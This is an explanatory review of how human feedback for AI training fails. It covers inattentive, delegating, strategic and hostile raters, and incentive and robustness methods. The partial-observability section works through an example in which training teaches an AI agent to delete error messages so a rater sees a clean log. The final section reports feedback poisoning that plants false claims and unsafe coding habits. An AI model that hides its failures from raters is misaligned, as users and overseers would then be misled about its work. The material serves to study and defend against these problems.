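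After the online research, participants' average confidence in the AI's answer went up, even when the answer was wrong. A participant who finds no problem with a wrong answer can reasonably become more confident in it. Suppose 20 minutes of research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts out 75% confident and finds no problem should become 81% confident. Averaged over the wrong answers, though, confidence should fall to 57%, because it drops to zero in the 30% of cases where the research exposes the error.

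An average rise therefore suggests that people gave too much weight to finding nothing, or that, as Recchia and colleagues propose, they took support for any part of the AI's answer as support for its conclusion. Misleading web pages may also have contributed, since the AI was wrong on only 12 questions and everyone researched the same ones. The research was still of some use, because participants moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

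The ten people without AI answers varied far more than the others. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, better than all 106 freelancers in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. The group was small and not randomly assigned, so this is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect if seeing the AI's answer pulls both strong and weak researchers towards the AI's own accuracy. A developer who shows every supervisor the AI's answer first may therefore improve the weakest supervisors' accuracy but lose the benefit of the strongest supervisors' skill.

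Both models date from 2023. Current models would get more of these questions right, and their remaining errors would probably be harder for a non-expert to find. Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to simple procedures and two-option questions. They don't rule out that a full debate would do better, though judges in debates also start with prior beliefs.

### Partial observability

Early theoretical work on learning from human feedback assumed that the rater sees everything the AI does. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied raters who see only part of it ("partial observability"). In their model, raters form beliefs about what happened and tend to prefer whatever they believe went better. The paper proves that under certain conditions, training is guaranteed to produce an AI that makes its performance look better than it was ("deception"), goes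 to excessive lengths to impress the rater ("overjustification"), or both.

Suppose an AI agent installs software and the rater sees only the log. The installation succeeds 60% of the time, whatever the agent does. The agent can leave error messages in the log or delete them. A success is worth 10 to the user. A failure with a visible error is worth 0, because the user can fix it, and a hidden failure is worth −5, because it does more damage before the user finds it.

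| | Leaves errors in the log | Deletes errors |
|---|---|---|
| Real average value | 6 | 4 |
| Average score from a rater who trusts every clean log | 6 | 10 |
| Average score from a rater who thinks 60% of clean logs are successes | 2.4 | 4 |

The trusting rater teaches the agent to delete errors, although this makes the user worse off. The rater in the last row knows that the agent deletes errors and exactly how often installations succeed. This rater gives each clean log a score of 4 (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5) and each log with an error a score of 0. Deleting errors still raises the agent's average score, because it guarantees a clean log. It would lower the score only if the rater thought that fewer than a third of clean logs came from successful installations.

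The agent doesn't have to intend to deceive, since training strengthens whichever action scores higher. A later section covers experiments in which training produced models that misled their raters. Overjustification would occur if an agent installed the software correctly and then spent another hour on an elaborate report that nobody needed, because reports impress the rater.

### Correcting for what the rater missed

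Letting the rater see the errors can remedy the misleading log, but this isn't always possible, and it doesn't help a rater who couldn't understand them. An alternative is to rely less on comparisons. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) used small language models and people short of time to imitate unreliable supervisors. They concluded that repeatedly refining the training labels matters more than optimising for such supervisors' preferences.

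Another approach is to keep the comparisons but interpret them differently. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) adjusts the Bradley–Terry formula for how closely annotators' choices are likely to match what they value. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods.

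A simplified example shows how such a correction can work. Suppose raters who notice a false claim choose the accurate answer 90% of the time, while raters who miss it choose at random. If they notice 30% of false claims, they choose the accurate answer 62% of the time (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5). The standard formula converts 62% into a score gap of only 0.5, so a false answer with slightly better style could easily score higher. A developer who knows the 30% figure can recover the 90% and use a gap of 2.2 instead. Without that figure, the developer can't distinguish these raters from people who notice every false claim but only slightly prefer accurate answers.

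Lang and Forré develop a more general theory. They treat an output as a set of features, such as validity or a security flaw in code. The rater's score is a weighted sum of the features they believe are present, where each weight is how much they like or dislike that feature. Suppose a rater misses a security flaw in a program and gives it a score of 5, believing that it works and is secure. A second program also works, but the rater notices the same kind of flaw and gives it −3.

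Suppose a rater scores two working programs that have the same kind of security flaw. The rater misses the flaw in the first program and gives it 5, but notices it in the second and gives it −3. If the developer knows what the rater believed in each case, they can infer that working code is worth 5 and a flaw is worth −8, so the first program should also get −3. The developer can therefore learn the rater's values correctly even from a mistaken score. If the rater had missed both flaws, a reward model that favoured security flaws would fit the scores just as well as one that penalised them. In practice, the rater must notice each kind of flaw that can occur at least some of the time.

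To use the method, a developer needs to know:

- which features the rater cares about;
- which features each output really has, including those the rater missed;
- which features the rater believed it had;
- that the rater's scores honestly reflect those beliefs.

The second requirement seems to defeat the purpose, since someone who can find every flaw hardly needs a rater to look for them. The rater still contributes a judgment of how much each flaw matters. That judgment is useful when a developer has to decide how much simplicity to give up for speed, but less useful for security flaws, which nearly everyone dislikes.

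Lang and Forré show that the developer doesn't need an exact list of the rater's features if the developer's own model can express them. They suggest using the internal representations of a very capable AI model to detect the real features. To estimate the rater's beliefs, a developer could prompt the same model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use a less capable version from earlier in its training. They have not tested the proposal, and they call this estimate its "most precarious assumption". A model can imitate a person's mistakes in what it writes while still representing the truth internally.

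### Belief models for a mixed group

A varied group may not contain a typical human evaluator, but if the raters are sincere and share the same values, the developer may still be able to work out how much they value a flaw. Suppose half the raters notice the flaw in a program and give it −3, while the other half miss it and give it 5. The average score is 1. If the developer knows that half the raters noticed the flaw and that working code is worth 5, the flaw must have lowered the average by 4, so its full value is −8. The developer doesn't need to know what each rater believed, provided that programs go to raters at random.

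Developers can estimate how many raters notice a flaw by planting known flaws in some programs. But the planted flaws must resemble the ones the AI produces, and developers can only plant flaws that somebody understands, so the estimates are least reliable where supervision is hardest.

The calculation also fails when raters' knowledge and values are correlated. For example, the raters who notice security flaws may be engineers who would take off 8 points, while the others would take off only 2 if someone explained the flaw. The average for the whole group is then 5, but the developer would still calculate 8, because the second group's opinion never affects a score. To learn what both groups want, the developer needs each group to notice the flaw at least sometimes.

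Dishonest raters cause more trouble. Suppose the hostile raters in the example population of 70 careful, 20 guessing and 10 hostile supervisors recognise the planted test questions and answer them correctly. The group then scores 83% on the test. On real comparisons, the hostile raters always choose the worse output, so only 73% of the group's choices favour the better one. A developer who attributed this gap to the raters' values would conclude that they want the better output only about 85% of the time, even though the careful raters always want it and the guessers' choices express no preference. If the developer then gave more weight to raters with high test scores, the hostile raters would get the most, because they answer every test question correctly.

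Several recent methods estimate reliability from the annotators' choices, without test questions. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates each worker's competence together with the scores of the outputs, and *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how often each annotator's labels match the likely true preference. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) let the chance of a reversed label vary between comparisons, so their method can account for someone who is reliable on poetry but not on tax law.

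Such methods can find a hostile minority if the other raters are mostly right. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which gives each comparison its own reliability weight, explicitly assumes that most comparisons are reliable. That assumption fails when most raters miss the same error. If nine raters watch the robot hand from the front and a tenth watches from the side, the tenth will disagree with the others whenever the hand misses the ball, and a method that learns reliability from agreement will give that rater the lowest weight.

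## Effort: inattentive raters, delegated work and how to pay for care

A rater who knows how to spot a false claim still has to spend time looking for it. Suppose a developer pays $1 for each comparison of two long answers and sees only the rater's click. A rater who reads both answers carefully takes four minutes and earns $15 an hour, while one who chooses at a glance takes 20 seconds and earns $180 an hour.

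Economists call this problem moral hazard, where one side pays for effort it can't observe and the other side bears the burden of making it. A factory can inspect the finished product, but *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why that is difficult with preference ratings. There is no answer key, and the developer can't judge a rater by the finished model's performance because the training data mix many people's choices, often with AI-generated data as well.

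### Guessing, shortcuts and delegation

A rater can save effort by guessing, by using a shortcut such as picking the longer answer, or by handing the task to a language model.

Inattentive raters do the least damage when they guess at random. *How Humans Help LLMs* models a rater who pays attention to a share η of the comparisons and picks at random on the rest. If attentive raters choose the better answer 90% of the time and η is 0.8, they choose it 82% of the time overall. As with other random errors, the reward model still learns to rank the answers correctly, but the gap between their scores is smaller.

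Now suppose the rater picks the longer answer on the 20% of comparisons that get no attention. If length is unrelated to quality, this rater also chooses the better answer 82% of the time, so the two raters get the same score on an accuracy check. But when two answers are equally good, the longer one now wins 60% of the time, and the reward model gives it a lead of 0.4. Adding more raters with the same habit doesn't shrink that lead, and as in the earlier example of short and long answers, training can turn it into a model that produces the favoured length 98% of the time.

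Delegation is harder to notice because it can make each individual rating better. If three raters work independently and are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If all three secretly use answers from the same language model, which is right 85% of the time, each rater becomes more accurate but the majority vote drops to 85%. They also agree perfectly, which looks like good work. If the developer hired them to catch that model's mistakes, their ratings will repeat those mistakes instead.

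### How often crowdworkers delegate

The first measurements of how often crowd workers delegate tasks to language models date from mid-2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from people's, and estimated that workers had used a language model for 33–46% of the 46 summaries, depending on the classifier's confidence threshold. With so few summaries, the true figure could be well outside that range. As a partial check, they used keystroke records to identify five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human.

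A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), found a rate of about a third on another platform, Prolific. In an experiment with 720 workers, asking them directly not to use language models and showing them the abstract as an image, so that they couldn't copy it, cut estimated use from 28% to 16%. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a language model was unreliable. Of the 31 whom the researchers had caught through strong evidence, such as pasted fragments of ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted it.

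The summaries that the classifier attributed to a language model were more alike than the human ones, but they kept more of the keywords that carried essential information (40% compared with 31%). They might have pleased a developer who only wanted good summaries, but would have misled one who wanted to learn how people summarise.

These figures are old, and writing a summary is more tempting to delegate than choosing between two short replies. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, the share was 60%. The survey doesn't measure how many workers delegate, only how many researchers noticed it, and researchers who worry about the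 problem may have been more likely to respond.

They relied mostly on circumstantial signs. Of the 44, 28 mentioned an AI-like writing style and 28 mentioned suspiciously fast work, while only five had used automated detectors. More than half excluded the suspect answers, but six kept them in the data without special treatment. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

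### Commercial rating work

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that contractors working on OpenAI's models lost their jobs for delegating their work to AI. Mercor, which hires some of these contractors, confirmed that it forbids the use of language models and removes anyone it catches using them. An internal document bars the people who review other contractors' work from using AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable, and from telling suspects what gave them away. There is no count of the contractors reviewers have caught, only one contractor's impression that there were "tons" in a group of thousands.

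A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they sometimes paid no attention and chose at random. The contractor also sometimes picked the worst output on purpose, which is a failure of honesty rather than effort.

Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, ran a programme to train Google's AI systems that was supposed to employ experts. According to internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc. and described by Futurism, contributors flooded the programme between March 2023 and April 2024 with "spam", including gibberish, false information and GPT-generated material.

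Employers cause some of the carelessness. According to OSnews, documents that Bloomberg obtained in 2023 showed that Google's contract raters had as little as three minutes to check some answers. Raters without specific expertise were assessing answers on subjects such as medication doses and state laws. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 US data workers by a union and an advocacy group. Their median pay was $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available. Among those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half said it was often too short to do the work accurately. People with complaints may have been more likely to take part, so these shares may not hold for data workers in general.

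A developer can test whether its time limits are too short by giving some raters more time and checking whether their choices change. If they do, an accuracy bonus is the wrong remedy, because raters under the current limits don't have time to read more carefully.

### Test questions with known answers

The usual way to catch careless raters is to mix in questions whose answers the developer already knows, often called golden questions. Suppose there are 20 of them, each with two options, and the pass mark is 14. A rater who guesses every answer has about a 6% chance of passing, while one who is right 90% of the time has a more than 99% chance. About one of the 20 guessers in the example population would pass.

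The test is much worse at catching people who make some effort. A rater who reads half the questions carefully and guesses the rest answers 70% of questions correctly and passes the test 61% of the time.

This check fails if raters can recognise the test questions. In a batch of 1,000 comparisons, a rater could answer the 20 test questions carefully and guess the other 980. This rater would pass more than 99% of the time, and the developer would believe the whole batch was about 90% accurate when it was close to 50%. Spotting even half the test questions raises a guesser's chance of passing from 6% to 61%. If the developer keeps reusing a small set of test questions, workers can easily identify them by comparing notes on which questions they have all seen.

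### Raters who respond to the bonus

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when raters adjust their effort to the test. It uses a principal–agent model, economists' standard description of an employer (the principal) who can't see how hard a worker (the agent) is trying.

1. The company announces a base payment, a bonus and a test with n questions.
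2. The rater turns down the job or chooses a level of effort, weighing the likely pay against the cost of working harder.
3. The company estimates the rater's effort from the test answers and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough.

The company wants to maximize the value of the data minus what it pays. It would do best if it could dictate the rater's effort and pay just enough for the rater to accept. Liu and colleagues prove that, with a well-designed bonus, the company's loss compared with this ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test questions, and that no pass-or-fail bonus can guarantee a faster rate. Going from 100 test questions to 400 cuts the loss by a little more than half.

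That is slow by the standards of ordinary statistics. If a rater's effort were fixed at a level that kept their accuracy well above the pass mark, the chance of failing by bad luck would fall exponentially as the test got longer. But a rater who knows that a longer test is more precise can work less and still have the same chance of passing. With a pass mark of 70%, a rater who is content with roughly a 90% chance of the bonus needs to be right 80% of the time on a test of 20 questions, 75% on a test of 100 and 72% on a test of 1,000. Because the rater's accuracy falls toward the pass mark, luck continues to affect who gets the bonus. The company can raise the mark to get more effort, but raters will then aim for just above the new one.

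The result depends on raters disliking risk. A rater who might work hard and still lose the bonus by bad luck wants higher pay to make up for it, so the company has to pay more when the test is imprecise. If raters cared only about their average pay, a single test question would be enough.

The company can avoid the sharp cut-off by paying a small amount for each test answer. Its loss is then proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of test questions, so 400 questions leave a quarter of the loss that 100 do. *How Humans Help LLMs* proves that no other kind of contract can improve on that rate in general. The disadvantage, according to Liu and colleagues, is that the company has less control over raters' effort.

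They draw two criteria for test questions from the model. The answers should be certain, because a wrong answer to a question that divides attentive people is weak evidence of low effort. The questions should also look like the ordinary ones and come from the same mix, so that raters treat them the same way. To find such questions, they used a reward model to pick the comparisons on which it was most confident. In most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model's predictions matched the human labels for more than 90% of the comparisons in its most confident tenth.

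The criteria conflict. If a reward model assigns near-certainty to one answer in a comparison, that comparison is probably easier than most, so a rater may get it right at a glance and then get harder ones wrong. A rater who delegates to an AI model will also do well, because questions that are easy for one model are likely to be easy for another.

In an experiment to test the criteria, 90 people on Prolific each chose the safer of two replies in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were test questions, and participants who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base pay. Half the participants saw test questions that looked like all the others, while the other half saw the same questions with an instruction such as "Please select Response 1 to receive the bonus".

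| Test questions | Accuracy on the other seven, for people who passed | For people who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions separated careful people from careless ones somewhat better, which is consistent with the second criterion. The evidence is weak, since 11 points is less than one question in seven and a guesser would pass two questions a quarter of the time. Every group in the experiment also had a bonus, so the results can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

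### Checking raters without an answer key

When nobody knows the right answer, a developer can compare a rater's choices with an expert's. *How Humans Help LLMs* calculates that this takes many checks. Suppose attentive people split 60/40 on every comparison, and the expert's choices follow the same odds. An attentive rater then agrees with the expert 52% of the time, and a guesser agrees 50% of the time. On three of the paper's four real datasets, telling good raters from poor ones with reasonable confidence would take at least 100 to 500 checks per rater. If a rater produces 1,000 comparisons a week, it might be just as practical to have experts do the rating, though their work would also need checking.

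The paper recommends showing raters some of the same comparisons twice. A rater who is guessing will repeat only about half of their choices, and this check also works when raters' tastes differ.

Repeated questions identify inattentive raters well only if attentive raters answer consistently. If the 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is typical of people who are trying, the gap in consistency between them and guessers is much smaller than the method requires. Repeated questions also can't detect shortcuts, because a rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, and one who asks a language model may be nearly so.

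### Peer prediction

Peer prediction pays raters according to how their reports relate to other raters' reports. *How Humans Help LLMs* cites Miller and others (2005) and Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) on this method.

Suppose two raters separately compare the same pairs of answers. The better answer appears first half the time, and a careful rater identifies it 90% of the time. Care costs a rater the equivalent of $0.20 per comparison, and guessing costs nothing. The company pays each rater $1 whenever their choices match. Two careful raters match 82% of the time, because both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. Each earns $0.82 per comparison on average, or $0.62 after the cost of care. A rater who guesses while the other is careful earns $0.50 on average, so a rater who expects the other to be careful is better off being careful too.

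However, both raters could do better by always choosing the first answer. They would match every time and earn $1 for no work.

One way to address this is to deduct pay for matches that would happen anyway. The company also compares one rater's choice on one pair with the other rater's choice on a different pair, and deducts $1 if they match. Two raters who always choose the first answer will match on this comparison too, so they end up with nothing.

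| What the two raters do | Average pay for matching | After the deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Both judge carefully | $0.82 | $0.32 |
| One judges carefully, the other guesses | $0.50 | $0 |
| Both always choose the first answer | $1.00 | $0 |
| Both always choose the longer answer | $1.00 | $0.50 |

The last row shows that the deduction doesn't stop raters from profiting from a shared shortcut. If the longer answer appears first half the time, two raters who always pick the longer answer match on every shared pair but on only half of the unrelated ones. They earn more than careful raters, without the effort. Two raters who consult the same language model can earn just as much.

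Raters paid by peer prediction can all adopt the same trick without arranging it, because length is an obvious thing to judge by and everyone can open the same chatbot. This weakens the defense that raters who don't know each other will find it hard to agree on a trick. Once a group judges by length, no member gains by becoming careful, since one careful rater would match the others only by chance. A group of careful raters also has no reason to change if length is unrelated to quality, because judging by length then earns nothing on average against a careful partner.

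A better reply is to combine peer prediction with test questions on which the longer answer is clearly worse, which penalizes raters who rely on length. To penalize raters who delegate to a language model, the developer needs questions that the developer can answer and the model can't, and those become harder to find as models improve.

Another problem is that a payment designed to make people read carefully can reward lying when raters' tastes differ. Suppose again that 60% of raters prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. A rater who prefers long answers would match a randomly chosen colleague 40% of the time by answering honestly and 60% of the time by choosing short ones. After the deduction, an honest choice loses $0.10 on average and a false one earns $0.10.

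## Honesty and motive: raters who want to steer the model

Some raters lie for money, such as one who prefers long answers but picks short ones because matching a colleague pays more. Others lie to influence the finished model. Strategic raters exaggerate their preferences to pull the model closer to what they like. Hostile raters want to make the model worse or have it serve an outside goal, such as spreading a rumour about a company.

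A developer should treat strategic and hostile raters differently. The developer wants to know what strategic raters really prefer, so the aim is to keep them from gaining anything by lying. With hostile raters, the aim is to limit the damage they do, because their wishes shouldn't count at all.

People adjust their feedback when they know that an algorithm learns from it. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants listened to songs after being told different things about how their behaviour would be used. The groups differed in how many "likes" and "dislikes" they gave. Many participants admitted "gaming" their algorithm, although a sizeable share said they had no wish to manipulate it. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) cites TikTok users who changed how they scroll after learning that TikTok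 uses scrolling to choose their videos. In the paper's mathematical model, such behaviour can help a platform at first, but it corrupts the data the platform needs to predict the effects of changing its algorithm.

These people were steering their own recommendations. One rater among hundreds has far less influence over a shared chatbot, and so has less reason to try to steer it.

### Averages and medians

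Suppose three raters say how technical a chatbot's answers should be. Their ideal levels are 2, 3 and 7, and the developer uses the average of their reports. If everyone is honest, the result is 4. The third rater can raise the result to 7 by reporting 16. If the scale stops at 10, reporting 10 still raises it to 5.

The others can exaggerate too. On a scale from 0 to 10, the first two would end up reporting 0 and the third 10. The average is then 3.3, and none of them can do better by changing only their own report. All three reports are false, and the developer would think the group is much more divided than it is.

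The median, or middle report, removes the incentive to exaggerate. With honest reports the median is 3, and it stays at 3 if the third rater reports 16. That rater can move the median only by reporting less than 3, which makes the result worse for them. The first rater can only push it up, away from 2, and the second already has the result they want. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by lying, whatever the others report. The median is strategyproof here as long as each rater, comparing two results on the same side of their ideal, prefers the closer one.

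The median ignores how far the third rater is from the others. Whether that is a loss depends on how harm grows with a rater's distance from the result. If harm is proportional to distance, the total is 5 with the median and 6 with the average. If being twice as far away is four times as bad, the total is 17 with the median and 14 with the average.

The median also doesn't protect against extra votes. If the third rater opens two more accounts, the reports are 2, 3, 7, 7 and 7, and the median is 7.

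### Exaggerating through comparisons

A rater who only chooses between pairs of answers can't report an inflated score, but can still exaggerate a preference by choosing more consistently than they honestly would. For example, a rater who would honestly choose the shorter answer 60% of the time, which implies a score gap of 0.4, can raise the implied gap to 2.2 by choosing it 90% of the time.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that estimate each rater's preferences separately and then combine them. It models each rater's score for an output as a weighted sum of the output's features. A strategic rater chooses false weights and answers every comparison as if they were real. The developer wants the highest average score across raters.

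One of their proofs uses a small example, and the table adds some invented features to it. Rater A cares only about humour and rater B only about detail. One answer has some of both, and the other is funnier but has no detail.

| | Mixed answer | Funny answer |
|---|---|---|
| A's real score | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| B's real score | 0.5 | 0 |
| Real total | 1 | 0.75 |
| A's score after pretending to hate detail | 0 | 0.75 |
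| Total with A's false score | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, the developer picks the mixed answer. If A pretends to dislike detail as much as they like humour, the developer picks the funny answer instead. A gains 0.25 and B loses 0.5.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can make the result almost as bad as possible by misreporting their preferences. Suppose 99 raters want a program that works, and one slightly prefers a broken program because of its colours. The broken program also has long variable names, which nobody cares about. If that rater claims to care enormously about long variable names, the developer may choose the broken program. In their proof, one rater can claim a preference as strong as everyone else's combined, so a tighter limit on how strong a preference can be would reduce the damage.

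Many developers fit one reward model to everybody's comparisons, which limits each rater's influence to their share of the data, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that raters can have a reason to lie once they understand the rule that combines their choices. In the earlier Borda count example, 60% of raters prefer the short answer and rank the long one second, yet the long answer wins with an average of 70%. Some of them could change the result by falsely ranking the very long answer, their last choice, above the long one. If 21 of every 100 raters did so, the long answer's average would fall to 59.5% and the short answer would win with 60%.

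Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about pooled comparisons. If a developer treats each choice between two responses as a separate vote, a false vote can only make the outcome of that choice worse for the person who casts it. They prove that ordinary pooled training comes close to such a vote if raters choose almost perfectly consistently and the training comparisons resemble the choices the model will face. The model must also keep the reward model's probabilities, so that on the whole it reproduces a 60/40 split among raters instead of always giving the answer the 60% prefer. The Borda example breaks this last condition because the developer always uses the highest-scoring of three answers.

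### The price of removing the incentive

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total score in the worst case.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting from the 1970s. If voters can rank the options in any order, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or only ever choose between two particular options. Suppose the first of ten raters always decides. That rater scores output a at 1 and output b just below 1, while the other nine score a at 0 and b at 1. The rule chooses a, whose total score is 1, although b's total is almost 10.

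Drawing lots to decide whose favourite wins doesn't solve the problem. If each of the ten has a different favourite and all of them like the same second choice almost as much, the lottery gives a total of about 1, while the shared second choice gives almost 10.

Such cases may be unusual. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a lottery of this kind on people's real choices about kidney transplants, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies. The lottery lost only a limited part of the best achievable total, because the data contained few conflicts between a small group with very strong preferences and a large group with weak ones. But under the lottery, as under ordinary pooled training and the policy with the highest total, some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data were worse off than if the model had chosen replies at random. A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum for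 each person, though this lowers the average somewhat.

Another option is to charge people for the harm their reports do to others. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies this idea, known as the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, to allocating resources among people who give feedback as comparisons. In the example with humour and detail, A would pay 0.5 for a lie that brings in 0.25. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical, and chatbot users seem unlikely to agree to such a charge. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, models effort and truthfulness together, a problem that peer prediction also tries to solve.

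A developer can also accept a weaker guarantee. The method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) limits how much a group can gain by lying, but it doesn't remove every incentive to do so.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid their impossibility result by adding assumptions. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has four steps.

1. For each rater, find the feature weights that best explain that rater's choices.
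2. Work out which other weights would also fit those choices reasonably well.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters. Repeat this for every combination of plausible weights, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by the worst result that any of these medians gives it, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The most important assumption is that the model can vary each feature independently, for example by adding humour without losing detail. The best policy then maximises every feature with a positive median weight and minimises every feature with a negative one. If the estimates were perfect, this would amount to a majority vote on each feature. A rater would gain nothing by exaggerating, because only the sign of the median matters. Lying about whether they like a feature could only hurt them.

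When comparisons are limited, estimation errors let a rater gain something by lying. The most a rater can gain is roughly proportional to κ√(d/n), where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ is larger when a rater's comparisons poorly cover what the model might do. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this limit. The comparisons have to cover every policy the model could end up with, not only the best one, because a lie could push the model towards any of them.

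The loss in quality is at most roughly proportional to

√(d/k) + κ*·k√(d/n)

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term comes from using the median instead of the average, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second comes from estimation errors, and it grows with the number of raters. To go from 10 raters to 100 without increasing the second term, a developer would need 100 times as many comparisons from each rater, or 1,000 times as many in total. The formula gives only an upper limit, so the real loss could be much smaller.

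Several other assumptions are needed:

- the developer knows which features matter, and each rater's score is a weighted sum of them;
- the developer knows who made each comparison;
- the raters are representative of the people whose preferences the model should follow.

Independent features are hard to find in practice. An answer can't be both complete and ten words long, and even in the example with humour and detail, neither answer had much of both.

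The first term also depends on the median approaching the average as more raters join. This happens if preferences are spread evenly around the average, but not if they are skewed, as with 2, 3 and 7. In the earlier example of the college advice chatbot, suppose the richer 60% give information about Pell Grants a weight of −1, and the poorer 40% give it a weight of 5. The average is 1.4, so including the information would be better overall. But the median is −1 however many raters the developer adds, so the method would leave the information out. The claim that the method converges to the best policy therefore doesn't hold for groups like this one.

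### Hostile raters

Under a strategyproof method, raters gain nothing by misreporting their preferences, but hostile raters can still vote openly for the worse output. Using the median can limit their influence when they are few. If 90 raters give accuracy a weight of 1 and 10 hostile raters give it −20, the average is −1.1 but the median is still 1.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) makes no assumption about what hostile raters want. In its model, an attacker sees the whole dataset and can change up to a share ε of the comparisons in any way, including both the raters' choices and the descriptions of the outputs. The same model covers honest mistakes, provided they affect no more than that share.

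A filtering step first deals with altered descriptions. The method then estimates the reward by fitting a reward model, setting aside the share ε of comparisons to which the model assigns the lowest likelihood, and fitting the model again to the rest. It repeats this until the fit stops improving much.

In the example population of 100 supervisors, ten of whom are hostile, about 73 choose the better of two programs, which gives a score gap of 1. Setting aside the least likely 10% of choices removes ten of the 27 wrong ones, leaving 73 right choices out of 90, or 81%. The gap rises to about 1.5, the same as without the hostile raters.

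The method removes unusual choices, whether the raters who made them are honest or hostile. If 60% of raters honestly prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, setting aside 10% of the choices would remove a quarter of the minority's votes and raise the gap in estimated reward from 0.4 to 0.7. Mandal and colleagues assume a single correct reward, so their method suits questions of fact better than questions of taste. The developer also has to choose ε in advance, without knowing how many raters are hostile.

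Sometimes the remaining data don't determine what a feature is worth. Suppose a working program is worth 5, and the data are consistent with an unfamiliar feature adding anything from −8 to 2, so a program with that feature could be worth as little as −3. In such cases, the method considers every reward that fits the data reasonably well and chooses the policy that does best under the worst of them. Here it would choose the program without the feature. This protects the developer if a hostile minority has hidden a security flaw, but it gives up as much as 2 points if the feature was useful.

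What the method guarantees depends on how well the comparisons cover the possible outputs:

| Coverage | Uses the worst plausible reward? | Limit on the loss grows with |
|---|---|---|
| The comparisons vary enough in every feature | No | Nearly ε |
| They cover the differences that matter for the best policy | Yes | ε^(1/4) for small ε |
| They also meet a further condition on how well they cover the best policy | Yes | √ε |

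To halve the limit, a developer would have to cut the altered share to a quarter of its original size in the last case and to a sixteenth in the middle one. The limits also grow with the number of features and the length of the task. If the hostile share stays the same, collecting more comparisons doesn't bring the limits to zero.

Coverage matters because the altered comparisons don't have to be spread evenly. If 5% of all comparisons are altered but only 2% concern a certain kind of security flaw, every comparison about that flaw could be false. No statistical method can recover the truth from those comparisons alone. The guarantee in the first row therefore requires each feature's variation to be large relative to ε.

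Mandal and colleagues tested their approach only in a simulated grid world and left language models to later work. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that a different method, tested on simulated robots and language models, made the learned reward more robust to several kinds of corrupted data. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers training that learns directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model, and protects it against a limited number of reversed choices. It notes that earlier work lacked defences for fixed datasets against attackers who want the model to behave in a particular way. *SAFER* (2025) looks inside the reward model for interpretable features that help researchers find and remove suspect labels.

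### Feedback from ordinary users

Some developers also train models on the ratings that users give while chatting. This seemed safe because users can rate only what the model writes, other people's ratings should outweigh any one user's, and many researchers thought that training on preferences mainly changed a model's style.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) found that one ordinary user's feedback could change a model for everyone who used it after the next round of training. In the experiments, models picked up false claims and unsafe programming habits. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores wouldn't have noticed.

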